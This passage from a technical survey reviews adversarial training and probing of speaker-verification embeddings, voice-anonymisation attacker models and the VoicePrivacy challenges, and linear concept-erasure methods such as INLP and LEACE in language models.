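Adversarial training closed 58% of the gap between Switchboard and the best matched data. The one-number calls were poor labelled training data for PLDA because they had no examples of a speaker changing phones, but the network could still learn from them how the two collections differed. Aronowitz's linear projection had more than halved the EER on a similar task, so large gains were possible without gradient reversal, although the baselines differ too much to compare the two methods directly.

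Language proved harder to remove. Rohdin, Stafylakis and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker verification using end-to-end adversarial language adaptation*, started from an x-vector network trained on 12,170 speakers. They used a critic instead of a classifier. The critic is a network that gives each vector a score and is trained to make the two languages' average scores differ as much as possible, while the encoder is trained to reduce that difference. They updated the critic ten times for each encoder update so that it wouldn't fall behind.

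Some versions also learned to identify speakers in the new language. The adaptation recordings had no speaker labels, so Rohdin and colleagues used information such as telephone numbers in place of labels. The last two columns show results with a simple correction that adjusts PLDA's covariances to fit the unlabelled recordings.

| Training on the new language | EER, 2018 test | EER, 2016 test | 2018, PLDA adapted | 2016, PLDA adapted |
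|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.01% | 11.55% | 9.05% | 8.01% |
| Stand-in speaker labels | 9.59% | 10.94% | 8.90% | 7.74% |
| Adversarial | 10.35% | 13.25% | 9.70% | 9.42% |
| Adversarial with stand-in labels | 8.89% | 9.88% | 9.15% | 8.10% |
| Adversarial, one layer only | 9.03% | 9.91% | – | – |

Adversarial training alone raised the error on both tests. Its objective does not keep speakers of the new language apart, so if every layer of the encoder can change, training may match the languages by giving different speakers similar vectors. Speaker labels discourage this, and so does changing only the first layer after pooling. The 2016 data also mixed Cantonese and Tagalog under one label, and the EER for Tagalog rose from 15.87% to 19.12%.

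Adapting PLDA removed most of adversarial training's advantage. On the 2016 test, it lowered the original network's EER to 8.01%, which was lower than any result from adversarial training without PLDA adaptation. After Rohdin and colleagues tuned the PLDA correction on labelled 2018 data, adversarial training with stand-in labels gave an EER of 8.28% on the 2018 test, compared with 8.51% for the original network.

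In *Adapting End-to-End Neural Speaker Verification to New Languages and Recording Conditions*, Bhattacharya, Alam and Kenny (2018) reported that adversarial training consistently improved on their unadapted model. They scored vectors by cosine similarity, without a PLDA model to compensate for the domain shift, so the encoder may have had more of it to correct.

### Microphones, rooms and devices

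In *Delving into VoxCeleb*, Chung, Huh and Mun (2019) obtained environment labels without manual labeling by assuming that two clips from one YouTube video share a recording environment. For each speaker, they took two clips from one video and a third from another. An environment network learned to place the clips from the same video closer together than clips from different videos, while the encoder learned to make the two distances equal. This target avoids the overshoot of gradient reversal because the encoder does best when the environment network cannot distinguish the two pairs, not when it ranks them wrongly. To create an unfamiliar channel, they played the test clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them again.

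Peri, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Robust speaker recognition using unsupervised adversarial invariance*, used no nuisance labels. Their network turns an x-vector into two vectors, one of 128 numbers and one of 32. A classifier predicts the speaker from the longer vector. A decoder reconstructs the original x-vector from the shorter vector and a copy of the longer one with about three quarters of its values missing, which makes the shorter vector the more dependable place to store information not needed to identify the speaker. Two more networks try to predict each vector from the other, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions inaccurate. Peri and colleagues then verified speakers using only the longer vector.

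In *Disentangled speaker and nuisance attribute embedding for robust speaker verification* (2020), Kang, Mun and colleagues also produce two vectors, but they use device labels. They train one vector to identify the speaker and the other to identify the recording device. Training also makes the device classifier as uncertain as possible about the speaker vector, and the speaker classifier as uncertain as possible about the device vector. It also reduces the correlation between matching coordinates of the two vectors. The device classifier learns to recognise devices only from the device vectors, so its uncertainty about the speaker vectors doesn't show that they contain no device information.

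Each of these three experiments includes a more familiar and a less familiar condition. The Chung rows show results for the 34-layer network with a moderate weight on the environment loss.

| Experiment | Condition | EER before | EER after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Original YouTube clips | 5.71% | 5.26% | −8% |
| Chung and colleagues | Replayed clips | 13.14% | 10.56% | −20% |
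| Peri and colleagues | Near microphones | 4.17% | 4.41% | +6% |
| Peri and colleagues | Far microphones | 14.97% | 12.79% | −15% |
| Kang and colleagues | Six devices used in training | 2.26% | 1.07% | −53% |
| Kang and colleagues | YouTube clips, after training on the six devices | 22.6% | 19.9% | −12% |

In the first two experiments, adversarial training helped more when the recordings were less like ordinary training data. In Peri and colleagues' experiment, it made results worse for speech recorded close to the microphone with no added noise, raising the EER from 3.34% to 3.99%. Chung and colleagues trained without augmentation, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain they could have got by adding noise and echo to the training data. The environment also remained detectable, since a test of whether two clips came from the same video still had an EER of about 26%, where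 50% is chance.

The Kang result is the opposite because its "familiar" trials can still involve a device mismatch. Speakers may enrol on one device and test on another, and the network had labels for exactly those devices. Training on six devices in an office helped much less on YouTube clips, where even the improved 19.9% was far worse than the 11.6% of an ordinary x-vector network trained on YouTube speech.

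Kang and colleagues also tried gradient reversal on the six devices. It lowered the EER of an older type of network slightly, from 10.72% to 10.37%, but raised the x-vector network's from 2.26% to 5.87%. They used one schedule for λ, so a different one might have done better, but Luu and colleagues also had trouble. Their model didn't converge when they trained everything from scratch, and worked only when they added the recording classifier to a network already trained to identify speakers.

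On YouTube clips much like its training data, Luu's adversarial model lowered the EER from 5.94% to 4.21% with cosine scoring and from 3.87% to 2.98% with PLDA. Training for longer without the classifier gave 5.83% and 3.92%, so the extra training doesn't explain the gain. But a public x-vector model trained on more data reached 3.10% with PLDA, so the practical improvement looks much smaller.

Their results on short clips from CALLHOME, a collection of phone calls, depend on which pairs they compared:

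| CALLHOME pairs | Scoring | EER, baseline | EER, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all calls | Cosine | 19.09% | 21.11% |
| From all calls | PLDA | 16.19% | 15.65% |
| Within one call | Cosine | 28.51% | 26.30% |
| Within one call | PLDA | 20.47% | 19.01% |

If most speakers appear in only one call, a true pair shares a channel and most impostor pairs don't. The channel then helps the system reject impostors, so removing channel information can raise the error. Within a single call, the channel helps much less. The pattern under cosine scoring fits this explanation, so the worse result on all pairs may be a sign that adversarial training worked.

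### When invariance must cost accuracy

Suppose voice vectors have exactly the same distribution on landlines and mobiles, and a classifier uses them to predict whether a caller is over 60. The classifier will then predict "over 60" for the same fraction r of callers on both. If 70% of landline callers and 30% of mobile callers are over 60, its error rate is at least |r − 0.7| on landlines and at least |r − 0.3| on mobiles. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.4, however good the encoder is.

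Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind for binary targets. Let d_Y be the distance between the two domains' label distributions and d_Z the distance between their distributions of vectors, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap (the Jensen–Shannon distance). If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

error in domain 1 + error in domain 2 ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

Making the vectors more alike reduces d_Z, which raises the lower bound on total error. The bound is loose, since for the callers it is only 0.06 when d_Z is zero. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which learn invariant features and minimise error on the labelled domain are fundamentally flawed when the label distributions differ.

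Equal label distributions don't guarantee success either. In Zhao's counterexample, inputs in the first domain lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Inputs in the second domain lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A single rule can classify both domains perfectly. Shifting both onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions identical, but class 1 is then the upper half of the interval in the first domain and the lower half in the second, so any rule that is right in one domain is wrong in the other.

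The counterexample undermines a common way of monitoring adversarial training. Ganin and Lempitsky suggested looking for low error on the labelled domain and high error from the domain classifier, but both values can be perfect while the error on the new domain is 100%. Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with gradient reversal on three collections of digit images with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell while accuracy on the labelled one kept improving.

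Speaker verification can partly avoid this drawback. Two speakers from different collections can share a vector without causing an error if the system never compares them. Rohdin and colleagues gave each language its own output layer for identifying speakers, so training didn't require the network to distinguish speakers of one language from speakers of the other. Luu and colleagues went further by using same-speaker pairs, which require independence from the channel only among one person's recordings. That requirement doesn't conflict with identifying the speaker.

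### Recent systems

System descriptions from NIST's 2024 evaluation mainly emphasize training data. For the condition that restricts training data, Farhadipour, Liu and colleagues (2025) entered an x-vector system trained from scratch on NIST's large telephone collection, described in *CL-UZH submission to the NIST SRE 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. For the open condition, they used a model pretrained on VoxCeleb2 and VoxBlink2, which has more than 100,000 speakers. Other teams start from large encoders pretrained on unlabelled speech in many languages.

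Further training on speaker labels, without labels for channel or language, can also reduce errors substantially. *Xi+* (2025) tested a final round of training that requires a wider margin between speakers. With cosine scoring on the 2024 evaluation, the EER fell from 15.6% to 11.7%.

Score calibration replaces each score s with αs + β without changing the vectors, choosing α and β so that the result can be used as a log-likelihood ratio. A positive α keeps the scores in the same order, so the EER within one condition doesn't change. Using a different β for each channel can align the channels' scores so that one threshold works for all of them, even if the channel can still be identified from the vectors.

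Explicit removal hasn't disappeared. In 2022, Silnova and colleagues still improved their results by projecting out gender and language. We also can't tell from a few system descriptions what every strong team does. Varied data hasn't solved the problem either. The systems that Shangguan and colleagues tested in 2026 still averaged an EER above 15% when the device or channel differed.

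## Fresh probes and informed attackers on cleaned representations, 2018 to 2026

Most experiments described so far measured verification errors, which don't show whether a nuisance can still be read from the cleaned vectors. From 2018, researchers tested this by freezing a cleaned representation and training a new classifier on it. Many of these tests were about privacy, so the property to remove was often the speaker's identity or sex rather than the channel.

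### A new classifier on frozen vectors

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early warning from work on text. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, they trained a recurrent network to turn tweets into vectors. A classifier used the vectors to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the author's race, gender or age, and used gradient reversal to train the recurrent network to make the adversary fail. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words. Every attribute had two classes of equal size, so chance accuracy was 50%.

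The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% during training and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on vectors from the same tweets. In the sentiment task, the adversary identified race with 49.0% accuracy and the new classifier with 56.0%.

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
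|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On tweets the network had never seen, the accuracy of predicting race in the sentiment task was even higher, at 59.7%. Adversarial training removed some information, but for gender and age it reduced the accuracy above chance by less than a quarter.

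Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the network had only memorised how to defeat the adversary on the training tweets. If it had, a new classifier trained and tested on those tweets should have scored at chance, but it scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. A more likely explanation is that the adversary failed to keep up with the network as it changed.

Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn the main task. When race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, the new classifier reached 60.6% after standard adversarial training, and adversaries with larger hidden layers raised that to between 63.8% and 69.4%. No setting reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance for every attribute.

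### Harder to identify, easier to verify

In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) tried to remove speakers' identities from the output of a speech recogniser's encoder. In their scenario, a phone runs the encoder and sends only its output to a server. They trained an adversary to identify which of 251 speakers was talking, and used gradient reversal with strength α to train the encoder against it.

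In a closed-set test, they froze the encoder, trained the adversary for five more epochs and tested it on other recordings of the same 251 people, where random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. In an open-set test, they trained a new x-vector network and PLDA model on the encoder's output, then used them to verify speakers who were not in the training data.

| Input to the test | Closed-set accuracy | Open-set EER | Word error rate |
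|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech features | 93.1% | 5.72% | – |
| Encoder without adversary | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Encoder, α = 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, α = 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

Adversarial training removed nearly all of the speaker's identity as measured by the closed-set test, but it made speakers slightly easier to recognise in the open-set test, both among men and among women.

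A system can be useful for verification and still usually fail to identify one of 251 speakers, because identification requires scoring the right person above 250 others, while verification compares a recording with one person at a time. Suppose the scores of true speakers and impostors follow bell curves with the same spread, and the EER is 20%. True speakers then average 1.68 standard deviations above impostors. But the highest of 250 independent impostor scores is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the impostor average, so the right speaker comes first only about 14% of the time.

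This doesn't explain why accuracy was as low as 2.5%, or why the two results moved in opposite directions. The choice of speakers may be part of the reason. The encoder had learned to defeat a classifier for 251 people, and the closed-set test used those same people. Different features may distinguish speakers outside that group.

The open-set probe was also stronger. It trained from scratch on 373,985 recordings, including noisy copies. The closed-set classifier trained on 27,535 and kept the weights that the encoder had been trained to defeat. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too small, trained on too few speakers or given the wrong α. Training a new closed-set classifier from scratch would have helped separate these explanations.

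### What remains in voice vectors

*Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) tested ordinary x-vectors from recordings of 62 speakers in 828 sessions. A probe with one hidden layer of 500 units identified the session about 45% of the time when the vectors were large.

Knowing the speaker already narrows down the session, so the 0.1% accuracy of a random guess is too low a baseline. If a vector identified the speaker perfectly and contained nothing else about the session, guessing among that speaker's sessions would be right 62/828, or 7.5%, of the time. The x-vectors clearly contained more about the session than the speaker's identity. Some of that extra information may have been the words and not the channel, because the data included four versions of each recording, three with added noise, music or speech, and a random split could put versions of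 one recording in both the training and the test set.

Raj and colleagues also found that adding noise and echo to the x-vector network's training data made it harder for probes to predict a recording's noise type and length from its vector. Speaker verification also improved. This augmentation therefore reduced some of the nuisance information in the vectors, as well as its effect on verification scores.

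Peri, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations*, probed the adversarial method that splits an x-vector in two without using nuisance labels. They trained a four-layer network to predict each property from the part meant to identify the speaker. Because this part has only 128 numbers, they also compressed ordinary x-vectors to 128 with principal component analysis. They don't report chance levels, so the table gives the accuracy random guessing would reach if the classes were equally common.

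| Property | Random guess | X-vector | Compressed x-vector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 5% | 91.0% | 83.3% | 57.4% |
| Type of noise | 25% | 94.9% | 92.2% | 76.2% |
| Room | 50% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Sentence spoken | 10% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 80.3% |
| Language | 25% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Speaker | 10% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.5% |

Adversarial training made the microphone much harder to identify, and compression alone accounts for less than a quarter of the drop in the probe's accuracy. But the probe was still right more than ten times as often as chance. The room and language were almost as easy to identify as before. Language may have survived because it helps identify speakers when most of them use only one language in the training data.

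Even so, verification improved. For distant microphones, the EER fell by 2.6 percentage points, although the probe could still identify the room 97.3% of the time. When Peri and colleagues added noise to the data used for adversarial training, verification improved further but the amount of nuisance information didn't fall.

### Gender, nationality and age

Luu, Renals and Bell (2022), in *Investigating the contribution of speaker attributes to speaker separability*, reserved parts of a 64-number voice vector for particular attributes. One classifier learned to predict gender from the first number, while gradient reversal discouraged the network from encoding gender in the other 63. They did the same for nationality, reserving about ten numbers. Deleting an attribute's reserved numbers should then remove that attribute from the vector.

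To check, they trained a new network on 50,000 of the remaining vectors.

| Vector | Gender accuracy | Nationality accuracy | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.47% | 75.92% | 4.22% |
| Split vector, nothing deleted | 99.49% | 72.38% | 6.68% |
| Gender deleted | 67.08% | 72.86% | 7.63% |
| Nationality deleted | 97.31% | 60.04% | 8.76% |
| Both deleted | 64.18% | 58.38% | 10.19% |
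| Always guessing the most common class | 70.77% | 59.55% | – |

Without gradient reversal, the probe still predicted gender with 98.27% accuracy after the gender number was deleted, so reserving a number for gender didn't keep that information out of the rest of the vector.

With reversal, the probe did worse than always guessing the more common gender, which would score 70.77%. Some gender information may still have remained, because Luu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can mislead when the classes are unequal. For example, a probe that is right for 67% of men and 67% of women would score below 70.77% overall, but it would also score 67% on a test with equal numbers of men and women, where chance is 50%.

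Verification became much worse. The EER rose from 4.22% to 6.68% before anything was deleted, probably because the extra training goals conflicted with identifying speakers. Deleting gender and nationality raised it to 10.19%, while deleting 11 arbitrary numbers from the ordinary network's vectors raised its EER only to 4.88%. Silnova and colleagues had found that deleting gender helped, but all of their impostors had the same gender as the true speaker.

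For age, Luu and colleagues used recordings of the US Supreme Court. Deleting the numbers reserved for age raised the EER from 3.52% to 4.41%. They give no probe result for age, so we can't tell from this increase how much information about age remained.

### Setting the evidence to zero

Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*, tried to hide a speaker's sex. They trained an encoder to compress each x-vector, an adversary to predict the speaker's sex from the compressed version, and a decoder to rebuild the x-vector from that version and the probability that the speaker was female. After training, they set this probability to 0.5 for everyone.

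They tested the rebuilt vectors with a classifier trained on ordinary x-vectors. Before protection, it ranked a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man 99% of the time. After protection, it did so 55% of the time, when chance would be 50%.

In a second paper, *A bridge between features and evidence for binary attribute-driven perfect privacy*, Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2021) called this test misleading because it showed only that the method worked against that one classifier. They repeated it with a classifier trained on protected vectors and tested two other methods. The cost in the table is the classifier's average logarithmic loss in bits, with the two sexes weighted equally and its scores recalibrated as well as possible. A cost of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 means the scores contain no information. The old test used more recordings than the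 new one.

| Treatment | Cost, classifier trained on ordinary vectors | Cost, classifier trained on protected vectors | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.72% |
| Deleting one direction | – | 0.58 | – |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2.36% |
| Normalising flow | – | 0.96 | 2.11% |

One minus the cost estimates how many bits of information the scores contained about the speaker's sex. When the classifier could train on protected vectors, this estimate rose from 0.01 to 0.26 for the adversarial method but was only 0.04 for the flow.

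A normalising flow is an invertible neural network that maps complicated data to simple distributions. Noé and colleagues trained theirs to turn each x-vector into a vector z whose first coordinate has mean μ for one sex and −μ for the other, with variance 2μ for both. The other coordinates follow the same standard normal distribution for both sexes. The log-likelihood ratio between the sexes is then

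((z₁ + μ)² − (z₁ − μ)²)/(4μ) = z₁.

The first coordinate, z₁, is therefore the total evidence about the speaker's sex. Because the map is invertible and the same for everyone, z₁ is also the evidence in the original x-vector. The method sets z₁ to zero and maps the result back. The distributions fit only approximately in practice, but if they fitted exactly, the protected vector would be independent of sex because the remaining coordinates are.

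The linear method in this comparison was not the best possible one, because it can leave a difference between the average female and male vectors. It deletes the direction w = S⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the averages and S is the covariance within each sex. For example, if S = [5 4; 4 5] and d = (1, 0), w points along (5, −4), and deleting it leaves a difference of (0.39, 0.49), which a linear probe can use. A linear method that made the averages equal might have done better.

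The flow's result also depends on a probe that Noé and colleagues trained on only 71 speakers and tested on 49 others. Its cost was 0.48 on the training vectors but 0.96 on the new speakers, so much of what it learned applied only to the training speakers. A probe trained on thousands of speakers might have found more.

*Hiding speaker's sex in speech using zero-evidence speaker representation* (2022) applied the method to synthesised speech. It notes that assigning each speaker a random sex could score better on the same kind of test, but the aim was to provide no evidence about the speaker's sex, not to mislead the attacker.

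### What the attacker knows

Voice anonymisation changes the recording itself so that it keeps the words but sounds like someone else. An attacker who has other recordings of a target then tries to find that person among the anonymised ones. A high EER is good here because it means the attacker often fails. Researchers rank attackers by what they know and how they use that knowledge.

| Attacker | Known recordings of the target | Verification system trained on |
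|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Left unchanged | Ordinary speech |
| Lazy-informed | Anonymised with the same system | Ordinary speech |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised with the same system | Speech anonymised with the same system |

*The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) distinguishes an ignorant attacker, who uses a network trained on ordinary speech, from a semi-informed attacker, who runs a public speech collection through the anonymiser and trains a new network on the output.

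A verification system trained on ordinary speech relies heavily on the sound of the voice, which the anonymiser replaces. Like a fresh probe on a cleaned vector, a retrained system learns to ignore the replaced voice and use whatever still distinguishes speakers, such as how long they hold particular sounds.

The difference can be large. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared anonymisers that process speech as it arrives. All results below use the same 2024 test procedure, which gave an EER of 5.16% on unprocessed speech.

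| Anonymiser | EER, lazy-informed attacker | EER, semi-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| TVTSyn | 47.55% | 14.57% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon, one target voice | 47.19% | 15.92% |
| Stream-Voice-Anon+ | 48.98% | 18.30% |
| DarkStream | 47.26% | 21.83% |
| LiveAnon | 48.75% | 32.28% |

All five systems look almost perfect against an attacker who doesn't retrain, and Stream-Voice-Anon+ ranks first. When the attacker retrains, LiveAnon is far ahead of the others and the equal error rate (EER) for TVTSyn falls by two thirds.

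### The VoicePrivacy challenges

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a public competition for anonymisers, used all three attackers in 2020 but only the semi-informed one in 2022 and 2024. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 36 systems that 13 teams entered in 2024. The EER was 4.6% on unprocessed speech, and six systems raised it to at least 40%. The highest EER, 49.5%, came from a system that transcribed the speech and read the text aloud in a synthetic voice, which lost much of the speaker's emotion.

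These averages can hide large differences between people. One system had an EER of 34% for women but only 20% for men. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that an average can also hide individuals who remain easy to identify.

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition the organisers then held for attackers. Eleven teams attacked seven anonymisers, including four of the six that had reached 40%. The best attacks lowered the EER by between 7 and 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% in relative terms, and changed the ranking of the anonymisers. The 49.5% system wasn't among the seven, so nobody tested it against these attacks.

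The original attacker trained a network on anonymised speech from only 921 speakers. For six of the seven anonymisers, the winning team instead took a network already trained to recognise speakers and adapted it to anonymised speech. A probe trained from scratch is not necessarily a strong one.

The sources differ on how much protection remained. Tomashenko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best anonymisers still had EERs above 25%. The 2026 paper gives EERs of 20% or more for the attacked systems in one place, but says in another that attacks reduced the EERs of the four leading systems to below 20%.

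An attack's EER is only an upper bound on protection, since a stronger attack may lower the figure again. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) nevertheless treats the semi-informed result as a lower bound, because semi-informed attacks are the strongest known.

This happened with the 2026 challenge. According to *Listen to the Features* (2026), it again assumes a semi-informed attacker. But Kim and colleagues report that the new attacker is stronger because it has already trained on a large collection of speech converted from one voice to another. They warn against comparing its EERs directly with those from 2024. The figures for their own anonymiser show how much the choice of attacker matters:

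| LiveAnon tested with | EER, lazy-informed attacker | EER, semi-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 procedure | 48.75% | 32.28% |
| 2026 procedure | 26.08% | 17.99% |

The lazy-informed attacker also improved greatly, although it hadn't trained on LiveAnon's output. It had trained on other converted voices, and probably learned from them which features tend to survive conversion. For one of the challenge's baseline anonymisers, the semi-informed EER was 3.98%, lower than the 4.75% for unprocessed speech.

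## Linear concept erasure in language models, 2016 to 2026

Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that a new classifier could still recover race and gender from vectors after adversarial training to remove them. Researchers on language models then turned increasingly to projections, which delete directions from finished vectors, as NAP had done in speaker recognition since 2004. They first chose the directions by hand, then learned them from labels, and by 2023 had a formula for the projection and a proof of what it removes.

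### One gender direction, then hundreds

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meanings of words. According to *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), their method subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", did the same for other gendered pairs, and found the main directions among these differences. It then removed those directions from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as the names of professions.

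Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that deleting gender directions from word vectors only covered up the bias. Words that had leaned towards the same gender still lay close together, so the distances between words could still be used to recover that leaning.

Ravfogel and colleagues' answer was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from labelled examples:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
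2. Delete the direction the classifier uses, so that its score is the same for every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

"Null It Out" tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on 7,500 male-leaning words, 7,500 female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones, labelled by their position along the line from "she" to "he". A linear classifier distinguished the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds of it. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% after INLP.

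Learning the directions worked much better than taking them from hand-picked word pairs such as "mother" and "father". Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after deleting ten directions taken from the hand-picked pairs. The vectors also remained useful after INLP, since their agreement with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489.

Gonen and Goldberg's objection still partly applied. Splitting the words into two clusters no longer separated male from female words, but a profession's original gender lean still correlated with the lean of its 100 nearest neighbours. The correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

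INLP can also delete a large part of a vector. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to online biographies, using 768-coordinate vectors from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. After they trained 300 classifiers in succession to remove gender from the vectors, accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

### The wrong direction to delete

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, showed why INLP may delete more directions than necessary. They described erasure as a game between a linear predictor θ and an orthogonal projection P that deletes k directions:

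min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

where xₙ is a vector, yₙ its label and ℓ the predictor's loss. For squared error, the best single direction to delete is Xᵀy, the covariance between the vectors and the label. INLP deletes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which contains the weights of the best predictor and usually points in a different direction.

For logistic loss, the game has no known closed-form solution. The paper's method, R-LACE, therefore also allows weighted averages of projections, which makes the problem convex, and alternately updates θ and P.

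With two classes, the covariance between the vectors and the label points along the line between the class averages. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, chose this line simply because deleting it makes the averages coincide. They found that this single deletion, called mean projection, was more effective than INLP in practice. In speech research, Aronowitz had already done the same for several classes at once in 2014, when he deleted the differences between dataset averages.

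The two directions can be far apart. In the earlier example about hiding a speaker's sex, the covariance within each class was [5 4; 4 5] and the class averages differed by d = (1, 0). Mean projection deletes d. A least-squares classifier uses the direction w = (5, −4), because the noise in the two coordinates is correlated and subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels some of the noise in the first. Deleting w still leaves a difference between the class averages, so INLP needs another round, which deletes the one remaining dimension.

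INLP can also damage features unrelated to the concept. Here, the classes have the same average on the second coordinate, but INLP deletes part of it because the classifier uses it to cancel noise. According to *LEACE*, Abhinav Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022, in theory and in experiments, that INLP causes needless "collateral damage" to useful parts of the vectors.

### LEACE and its proof

*LEACE* proves that vectors linearly guard a concept if and only if every class has the same average vector. The earlier argument from Jensen's inequality shows that equal averages are sufficient.

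To see that they are also necessary, take two classes, Z = 0 and Z = 1, with averages μ₀ and μ₁, and let p be the share of vectors in class 1. Under logistic loss, the best constant guess gives every vector a probability p of belonging to class 1. Now add a linear term vᵀx to the predictor, starting from v = 0. The gradient of the average loss with respect to v is

E[(p − Z)x] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

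If the averages differ, a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss below that of the constant guess. So if no linear predictor beats the constant guess, the averages must be equal. The right-hand side is also minus the covariance between x and Z, so guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance. *LEACE* proves the same result for any number of classes.

When the data contain outliers, two classes can have equal averages and still be easy to separate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues identify this as a weakness of mean projection. Suppose that along one direction all 100 vectors in one class are at 0, while the other class has 99 at 1 and one at −99. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies, but a threshold at 0.5 still classifies 199 of the 200 vectors correctly.

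An edit that replaces x with Px + b changes the covariance from Σ_XZ to PΣ_XZ. It therefore guarantees guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. This determines which directions P has to delete, but not what P does with the rest of the vector. Among all such edits, LEACE picks the one with the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

Here W = (Σ_XX^(1/2))⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which reverses a matrix as far as possible. Multiplying by W, called whitening, rescales the vectors to unit variance in every direction. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. LEACE whitens the vector, finds the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. The whitening step resembles WCCN but uses the total covariance.

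Whitening makes the optimality proof short. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of whitened coordinates, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. We can rotate the whitened coordinates so that only the first few covary with the concept. The edit must drop those few, and changing the weight of any other would only add to the squared error.

With two classes, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − d · wᵀ(x − E[X])/(wᵀd), where w = Σ_XX⁻¹d.

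So LEACE measures the vector along the classifier's direction w but moves it along d. The table shows each method applied to the two-dimensional example. The classes are equally common, the overall average is zero, and INLP uses a least-squares classifier.

| Method | Edited vector | Difference between class averages | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | Component along (5, −4) deleted | (0.39, 0.49) | 1.25 |
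| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | None | 10.25 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | None | 5.25 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | None | 2.05 |

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.8x₂, its best estimate from the second. This adds no information about the class, because the edited vector already contains x₂. But it keeps the vector closer to the original, which helps if a later part of the model works best when the first coordinate has typical values. The projection is oblique, meaning it doesn't move vectors at right angles to the space it keeps.

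### Erasing concepts inside language models

*LEACE* also tested the method on BERT's vectors for the biographies. Deleting one direction left linear classifiers no better than chance at predicting gender. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their profession correctly, measured as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

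When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158. One likely reason is that equal averages over all biographies don't guarantee equal averages within a single profession, such as nursing. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2020. In their experiments on professions, they trained each INLP classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

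The choice of eraser can also change what an experiment seems to show about a model. *LEACE* repeated an earlier study that removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one BERT layer at a time. With 18 categories, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 directions without reducing a classifier to guessing the most common category, while LEACE needed to delete only 17. The damage to BERT's word predictions was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, which did little damage before layer 8.

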